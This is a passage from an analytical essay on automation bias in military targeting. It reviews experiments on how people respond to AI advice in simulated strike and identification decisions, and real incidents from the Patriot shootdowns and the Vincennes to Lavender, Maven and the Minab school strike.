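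A more direct test would vary when the label appears. Researchers could show the clip, remove it, and only then display the word "armed". A label shown after the clip can change the operator's memory or answer, but not how the object looked. If it had as much effect as a label shown during the clip, there would be little reason to think that labels alter perception. If the label shown during the clip had a much larger effect, it must have influenced how people looked at the clip or what they saw, and eye tracking could help to tell which.

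## Experiments on AI advice in simulated military decisions

The label "armed" may affect how the operator sees the man with the hoe, but the operator still has to decide whether to accept it. Several groups of researchers have given people advice from a real or pretend AI system in simulated military decisions and recorded how they responded. In one pair of experiments, people usually abandoned their own answer when a machine contradicted it. In others, soldiers ignored the machine's labels or trusted its proposals less than a human analyst's. Differences in what the experiments measured and in whether people could check the advice explain much of this disagreement.

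### Advice that nobody could check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a simulated armed drone. In the first, 135 students sent the drone to 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings, for about two-thirds of a second each. Each picture was marked with a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to remember which symbol it had carried.

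The student answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then gave its view. The student answered and rated their confidence again, and finally chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with the student in half the trials, regardless of who was right, so its advice was worthless. The students did not know this. The robot had told them that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decision was theirs. They never found out whether an answer was correct.

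To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so nobody could protect civilians by never firing. The second experiment gave the same task to 423 American adults online.

| | Students | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right, all trials | 72.1% | 65.0% |
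| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their choice about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's 41.3% is worse than guessing. When a person who is right 65% of the time disagrees with a random adviser, they would still be right 65% of the time if they never gave way, but only 35% of the time if they always did, because there are only two possible answers. The online group's result was closer to the 35%.

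When the robot agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time, so accuracy in those trials hardly changed. Over a whole session, the robot therefore lowered accuracy by about half the amount shown in the table. The drop was roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group, if first answers were equally accurate whether the robot agreed or disagreed.

People reversed their answers mainly when they were unsure of them. Those who reversed had begun with an average confidence of 49 in the first experiment and 50 in the second. Those who kept their answers had begun at 66 and 67, and their confidence fell by 8 or 9 points. Among those who reversed, students were no more confident afterwards, and online participants were only slightly more confident. When the robot agreed, confidence rose by 16 points in both experiments, although its agreement was uninformative.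 An operator who guesses "military truck" and then sees the same label on the screen could gain confidence in the same way, even if missing data had made the label uninformative.

The robot's human appearance explains little of this. Students followed the projected robot as readily as the physical one. Each online participant saw one of three robots, the plainest of which gave its verdicts only in a text box, as targeting software might. Participants reversed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements with it, compared with 67.9% for the talking humanoid. On average, the online group rated the robots' ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

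Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is a better term for it than automation bias. People greatly overestimated the robot, but the only evidence they had against its advice was their own fading memory of a picture. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have followed random advice from a person just as often. The researchers stress that the task did not resemble real target identification and was not especially stressful, and that the participants lacked relevant expertise.

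### Friend or enemy aircraft

In another experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents used a guide to wing and tail shapes to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. A careful observer could often work out the answer from the picture. Respondents practised five times and were told whether they were right. They then did ten more rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some features partly or completely hidden.

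In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and the respondent could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had gone through extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This is far below the rates for the robot, partly because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If the advice was right half the time at random, it contradicted the first answer in about half of the rounds, however skilled the respondent was. So if almost every change was towards the advice, people switched to the adviser's answer in up to 46% of disagreements, which is closer to the students' 58%.

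These changes do not measure automation bias, because the 23% includes cases where the advice was correct or came from a human. People also did not consistently prefer the AI. They switched most often when the advice came from a human analyst with extensive testing and training. When the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for an AI than for a human.

Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% further up, and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

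The pattern is statistically clear, but the differences are modest, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching less also does not necessarily mean judging better, since a person who rejected all advice would never switch.

Many respondents were probably guessing, too. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and tossing a coin would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by accepting advice, and good reason to accept it from an adviser described as thoroughly tested.

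### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated this experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To study the effect of wrong advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians in 9.0%.

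Both figures look low partly because the researchers divided the number of errors by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and could not mislead anyone. They also used a regression, a statistical model, to estimate the error rate in only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI. The estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, roughly double the earlier figures because about half of the advice was right.

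The table shows how the published counts produce these percentages. The rows marked "about" assume that exactly half of the advice was right.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 229 | 718 |
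| As a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of rounds with right advice | about 89% | about 90% |

Even the regression understates how often people gave up a right answer, because someone whose first answer was already wrong had nothing to change when the adviser made the same mistake. During practice, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as good as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a right answer about 200 times for the cadets and 410 times for the civilians. On that assumption, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 10% of those cases and civilians in about 35%. These estimates are rough, because people practised without a time limit, but they are easier to compare with the reversal rates for the robot.

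The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Only a person whose first answer was wrong can reject right advice, but Kahn and colleagues counted every failure to switch after right advice as aversion. They used this count to conclude that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. At the cadets' practice accuracy, the first answer would have been wrong in about 59 of their roughly 258 rounds with right advice, but the paper reports 229 cases of aversion. In most of those, the cadet must have already given the right answer and kept it.

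The civilian count has the same flaw. For all 718 cases to be rejections of advice, nine in ten first answers would have had to be wrong. The published figures therefore do not show that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that cadets and civilians were equally averse. The paper acknowledges that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, but many of the people counted received no advice that contradicted their answer.

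Subtraction gives rough estimates of the true rates. Cadets switched to right advice about 29 times in roughly 59 opportunities, or half the time. Civilians switched about 78 times in perhaps 380, or one in five. Cadets may therefore have been better both at resisting wrong advice and at accepting right advice, though these estimates would change considerably if first answers were more or less accurate than they were during practice.

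It is not clear why the cadets did better. They were more skilled at the task, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after the regression controlled for practice scores. They knew more about AI, and they took part three years later, when many more people had used it. They were also more sceptical of AI. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while among civilians, the share who agreed was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but say that their study design cannot prove it. Fewer than half of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, so more careful cadets may have been more likely to take part.

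The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Civilians made almost no distinction. Neither group responded significantly more to an AI than to a human. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, 14% against 6.5% for cadets and 23% against 11.6% for civilians. On either count, cadets switched a little over half as often as civilians.)

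### Labels on a video

In the aircraft experiments, people saw the advice after they had given an answer. Targeting displays usually show the label on the picture from the start, and so did a 2024 experiment with 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe it in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article in the Australian Army's journal.

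Each cadet played a gunner who used a remote weapon to protect a patrol. The cadets watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and could click to shoot. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips, boxes and labels imitated the output of recognition software, and the labels were sometimes wrong.

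The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision. In contrast, the volunteers who compared faces followed labels even when experimenters had told them not to.

But the cadets did not do well without the machine's influence. In the series with the rifle and the camera, they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held the camera. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, which converts a sum of effects into a probability, they imply that in the sharper clips cadets were right about 93% of the time when they should have shot, but only about 29% of the time when they should have held fire. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistaken shots, but they had no measurable effect.

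Dobos and colleagues offer several explanations. They had told the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to disregard them. The cadets could also see the objects for themselves, and people may trust their own eyes more than an unfamiliar technology. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect. The 81 cadets made about 970 decisions, which the researchers divided among four analyses. On the scale where the camera had an effect of 1.72, the standard errors for the labels were between 0.2 and 0.4. Errors of that size rule out an effect as strong as the camera's, but not one a third as large. The labels also had no significant effect with the blurrier clips, which were closer to a drone's view of a man with a hoe, but those estimates were less precise.

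### Strikes proposed by software or by an analyst

The largest experiments with military participants tested whether people judge a proposed strike differently when the intelligence comes from a machine. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) reconstructed the interface of a real AI targeting system. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*.

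Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was greatest when the strike was expected to cause a lot of civilian harm, and it shrank when the display showed more of the information behind the recommendation. According to the abstract, this detail reduced aversion to the algorithm, but Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that it eliminated the difference.

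Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in these experiments. He argues that few of the legal and ethical scholars who claim that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets have tested this, and that repetition risks turning the claim into conventional wisdom. He also describes his work as a single study with clear limits.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers approve targets simply because a computer proposed them. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in a person, and people can trust both too much. Suppose participants approve 70 of 100 strikes proposed by analysts and 60 of 100 proposed by software, when only 40 in each group are justified. They are warier of the software, yet they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes that it proposed. (These numbers are invented.)

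Calling the difference "aversion" also assumes that the software was at least as reliable as the officers. If participants had reason to think it was less reliable, their caution was sensible. Similarly, a display that leads people to approve more strikes is an improvement only if most of the additional strikes are justified.

One of Schneier's readers contrasted the findings with press reports that Israeli operators approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds, and wondered whether people behave differently when researchers are watching. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes their project as an experimental survey with simulated scenarios. An officer answering a survey does not have to work through a long list of targets while a commander waits, so the findings and the press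 reports could both be accurate.

### Why the results differ

The experiments put people in different positions and counted different things.

| Experiment | Participants | Means of checking the advice | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and the public | Memory of a brief picture | Reversals after a disagreement |
| Horowitz and Kahn | The public | Picture and guide, in easier rounds | Changes of answer after any advice |
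| Kahn and colleagues | American cadets and young civilians | Picture and guide, in easier rounds | Changes to wrong AI advice |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian cadets | The video itself | Right decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Whatever detail the display gave | Willingness to approve a strike |

Of the possible explanations, people's ability to check the advice best fits these results. People deferred to the robot most often when they could check its advice only against their memory, and labels had no detectable effect when cadets could watch the person and the object on video. In the experiments with masked faces, people likewise relied more on an algorithm when they could see less of the face. But these studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

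The evidence that uncertainty makes people more receptive to advice is firmer, because some experiments compared answers within the same task. People who reversed their answer to agree with the robot had been less confident than those who resisted. The effect was small in the aircraft survey, where respondents switched answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Each additional practice round they had got right lowered switching by about 1 point.

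Time pressure cannot explain the high reversal rates. The people who worked with the robot saw the pictures briefly but had unlimited time to answer, and they reversed their decisions more often than people who had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft. The survey cannot isolate the effect of time, because its harder rounds allowed less time and also hid more of the aircraft.

All three military groups showed little sign of deferring to machines, but the experiments don't establish that military training was the reason. Only the West Point study compared soldiers and civilians on the same task, and the groups also differed in skill and in the year they took part. None of the experiments gave soldiers the memory task with the robot, so we don't know whether cadets who resist wrong advice about a visible aircraft would also resist it when they could not check.

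The stakes were hypothetical in every experiment, but they seem to have had some influence. Shereshevsky cites research suggesting that people are reluctant to rely on machines for risky decisions. The robot experiments show that this reluctance has limits, because people who had just seen pictures of children and a bombed site still reversed most of their contested answers. However, they were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", and the Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the software when many civilians might die.

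This caution could help when a data gap leads software to mistake a farm lorry for a military truck. It would help less if the gap made the software overlook the people around the lorry, because the screen would then show a low estimate of civilian harm and the operator would have less reason to be cautious.

### How close the experiments come to a hidden data gap

The robot experiments most closely resemble the situation of an operator who does not know that a system lacks appropriate data. The evidence was ambiguous, and participants could not check the advice and never learned how often it was wrong. The robot warned them in general terms that it could make mistakes, which is similar to what many operators already know about their software, but it did not tell them that the advice they were receiving was worthless.

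In the aircraft experiments, the researchers falsely told some participants that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training "under these conditions". They decided at random whether its advice was right, so it was no more reliable than the adviser still in testing. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for the supposedly well-tested adviser. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, and it was a reasonable response to what the cadets had been told. But if there were a hidden data gap, an operator who responded the same way would rely on test results that no longer apply.

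The robot's advice was random, but a data gap usually produces systematic errors. Random advice that contradicts someone is sometimes right, so some of the reversals in the robot experiments corrected mistakes. Software that labels every covered lorry "military" never corrects an operator who mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one. Suppose an operator working alone would recognise 72% of civilian covered lorries as civilian, and gives way in 58% of disagreements with the software. For these lorries, the software disagrees only when the operator is right, so the operator's accuracy falls to about 30%, compared with the 54% the students managed when the robot disagreed. The students defended right answers better than wrong ones, so 30% may be too low. Even so, an experiment with random advice can understate the harm from a consistent error.

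The results may also look too favourable because, with both the robot and the aircraft adviser, people committed to an answer before they received advice. An operator who sees the picture and the label together may never form a separate opinion. The Australian experiment did show both together, but its cadets could see what the stranger was carrying, and the researchers had warned them about the labels. None of these experiments combined a label shown with the picture, evidence too poor to check the label, and an undisclosed failure.

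The experiments also did not test the accuracy paradox, because the robot and the aircraft adviser were wrong about half the time from the start and never had a long run of success. Neither adviser gave a confidence percentage with its answers, so the results do not show how people respond to a high figure, such as 91%, that is no longer meaningful.

Finally, the experiments provide little evidence about targets or civilians that a machine misses. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could measure only commission errors, because people could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Likewise, the robot always gave a verdict. An operator on the loop may instead have to notice a shelter full of people that the software has not marked.

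## What incidents with real weapons and targeting systems show

Real incidents involve live weapons and people who may die, which the experiments could only imitate. They are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody can rerun them without the machine, and governments often keep secret what was on the screen. The public also learns mostly of incidents that went badly wrong, so these cases can show that a kind of failure occurs but not how often.

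### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and, after the shootdowns, led the Army's efforts to make its operators more vigilant. A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry also published findings in 2004, as did the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, in 2005.

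Patriot's software classifies the objects its radar detects by how they fly. As the Tornado descended towards its base, the software misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British board found that the criteria for this class were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. Friendly aircraft normally identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal. It was also short of communications equipment, so its crew could not see what was happening in the wider airspace.

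The display showed the crew an anti-radiation missile heading towards them, and they had about one minute to decide. The track met the conditions for firing in self-defence, so they fired. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board considered the crew fully trained but criticised the content of their training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had little preparation for recognising false alarms.

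False alarms mattered because real missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Software that mistook one friendly sortie in 20,000 for a missile would make about two such mistakes over the campaign. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Rare targets had the same effect in the earlier road example.

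Hawley traces the trouble to Patriot's design. An engineer at the main contractor told him that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, where the sky was more crowded and tracks were more ambiguous. This was much the same problem as distribution shift, although nobody had trained the software on examples. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

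That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army came away confident in automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. This looks like the accuracy paradox in a whole institution, since apparent success made the Army less prepared for the system's mistakes.

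Hawley warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But a technical specialist on the Army's own inquiry also told him that he had predicted in that paper everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that they could check targets again before firing. The system could then stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 in its search area instead of a ballistic missile.

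An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it judged that there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

Automation bias is at most part of the explanation for either shootdown. The people who shot down the Tornado had a minute to act and could reach little evidence that contradicted the label, so they did not clearly show automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition. They followed their training and rules, and much of the over-trust lay with the people who had written those rules. The F/A-18 was shot down mainly because of confusion about the system's mode. An order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire, so the shootdown did not depend on anyone believing the label for long.

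Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the controls. A general described the crew's job to the laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Hawley is no longer sure any amount of training would be enough, because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods.

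Crews of other systems have made similar mistakes. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that on 22 December 2024 the cruiser shot down the US Navy jet after the ship's crew misidentified it as an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The Navy's investigation described a series of problems before the launch, so trust in a display alone does not explain the mistake.

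### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Unlike in the Patriot cases, the crew made the mistake even though the ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly. The system's recordings later showed an airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code.

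The display made some of this hard to see. A small screen showed altitude as a number but didn't show whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them. One crew member had also left an identification device pointed at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport the flight had just departed from. The device picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

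The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when crew members reported an F-14 descending towards the ship and gathering speed. The aircraft did not respond to radio warnings. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat.

The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. The inquiry suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw and heard to fit that expectation. In the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) notes that later investigations, including the magazine's own, also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

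The crew identified the airliner as an F-14, and the computer's readings contradicted them. P. W. Singer, a writer on military technology, argues instead in *Wired for War* (2009) that the crew trusted a computer symbol that made the airliner look like a fighter. Another explanation is the design of the system. Aegis had transferred the airliner's first track number to a different aircraft, which was descending, so someone who asked about the old number could have received correct data for the wrong plane.

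Either way, the crew would have done better to rely more on the recorded altitude and civilian code, so a general instruction to distrust the machine would not have saved the airliner.

### Stanislav Petrov

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the display showed an American missile launch and rated the warning highly reliable. Reports of four more launches followed. The centre's satellites detected missiles by the glow of their exhausts, and sunlight reflected from high clouds had produced a similar signal. The designers had not prepared the system for that combination of sun, cloud and satellite position.

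Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that an American first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that ground radars had not confirmed an attack. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first, because missiles would not have come within radar range for some minutes.

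Invented numbers can illustrate his first reason. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 100,000, and only 1 attack in 100 would begin with five missiles. Suppose a new system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting such an attack on any night. The false alarm is then about 10,000 times as likely as an attack that begins with five missiles.

It is well established that the alarm was false and that Petrov reported it as false. His thinking is known mainly from interviews he gave years later, in which he admitted that he had not been certain. His job was to report, not to order a launch, so no one can say whether a different report would have led to war. He may also have been right by luck. An officer who distrusted every alarm would have made the same report that night, but would also have dismissed a real attack.

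Petrov had an advantage over the Patriot crew because he knew what a real attack should look like, and five missiles did not fit. The Patriot crew saw what appeared to be a single missile flying towards a radar, which is what an anti-radiation missile does.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call that Israel had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. A related system, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people.

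The officers described the kind of data that leads to systematic errors. Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name, and people whose phone had once belonged to a militant. One source said that those who trained the system had counted some civil defence workers as militants, which would mean some training labels were wrong.

The army reportedly checked a sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, found it was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wider use. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 mistakes. But the sources said the score needed to mark someone changed from day to day. A lower threshold would add weaker matches to the list, and the 90% figure from the sample would no longer apply.

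One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, one reviewer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. According to the report, the armed groups had no women fighters, so the check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The Guardian then pointed to a 2023 talk in which an officer from Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find members of Hamas. The officer also said that people made the decisions.

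Later reporting casts doubt on the idea that a 20-second glance was the standard procedure. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the rules had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a prediction by Lavender, and that the number fell to one when the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained personnel had attacked people without any such support. Both accounts could be true if practice varied between units and over time. Lavender's existence and its use by analysts in targeting are established, but claims about how often they approved its output without a real check remain allegations.

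Even if the first account is accurate, automation bias may not be the best name for what it describes. The officers said they knew about the 10% error rate and were under pressure to produce more targets. According to this account, senior people had decided that the errors were acceptable, and a reviewer who approved a name in 20 seconds was carrying out that decision. Showing reviewers a better measure of uncertainty would have changed little unless commanders had also given them the time and authority to act on it.

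### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Cooper said publicly in March that American forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. Five people familiar with the matter said that Israel was using Maven too, according to a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

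American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, 5,500 by 11 March and, by O'Connor's figures, 13,000 within a month. The number proposed by the software is less clear. The Decoder cites reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day, while Air Force Times cites a figure of hundreds of strike coordinates.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, and some targets had been in American databases for years, so this is not the time anyone spent on a target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that human analysts are still responsible for validating the AI's labels, and that Maven makes this quick. Validation may be quick because the software has gathered the evidence in one place, or because people look at less of it. No public record shows which was more common in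 Iran.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that there was extremely little time to review intelligence and that mistakes would follow. Other former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. These are informed opinions, but none comes from a published record of how operators used the software.

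### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children. A July letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175 dead. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

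President Trump at first blamed Iran. By 11 March, a preliminary military investigation had found that the United States carried out the attack, according to two officials quoted in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Satellite images and verified video support that finding. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared, so all accounts of the cause come from anonymous officials, outside analysis and journalists' reconstructions.

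The data problem is the best-documented part of the Minab school strike. The school was once inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American databases still listed the site as military. Images from 2013 show a single compound, and images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A satellite photograph from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings.

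The analyst wrote the note in 2019 in a tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached it. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that people reviewed the building several times but no one updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual input, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its replacement is years late.

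No one has published what Maven displayed about the site. The fullest account of its role is a Bloomberg investigation from September, summarised in a partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that staff had used Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no such flag for Minab.

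If this is right, the staff's mistake resembles an omission error, because they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. But they seem to have been wrong about what the software did, not just how well it worked. Maven's maker, Palantir, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The staff may therefore have been relying on a check that did not yet exist. Palantir also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

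Erfan's headline goes further than the findings. The officials named overreliance on AI as one contributing cause, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site before the strike. The New York Times (2026) had earlier reported that investigators looked into the role of AI, and that officials thought the strike probably reflected a common human error. The later account draws on a more complete inquiry, but both rely on unnamed officials.

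Commanders' haste is another explanation. Two of CNN's sources said in July that senior commanders had ignored warnings about the intelligence out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists, according to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) from Consortium News, an outlet strongly critical of the war. Target vetting, a procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it remains unclear whether anyone used it for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

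The mistake could have happened without AI, as it did at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Reviewers had passed over the outdated entry for years before the war. Maven may have changed how many old entries became strikes in one day and how much time people had to look at each. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error.

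The strike is therefore strong evidence that bad data can pass through a modern targeting process, but weaker evidence of automation bias. To establish the bias, investigators would need to show what the reviewers saw, what other information they could have checked in the time they had, and whether they would have checked it if they had not been relying on Maven.

### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

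On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that false intelligence prepared with AI had almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The intelligence, which circulated across the US military in the spring during the war with Iran, described a ship in the Middle East carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

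According to CNN's sources, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo list, then used AI again to turn the result into an intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air, and personnel were preparing to board, when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the intelligence "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarizes the incident in detail.

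All of these are allegations from anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) cites four. The Pentagon did not comment, and Brittiney V's newsletter piece *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026) points out that neither the ship nor its real cargo has been identified publicly. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

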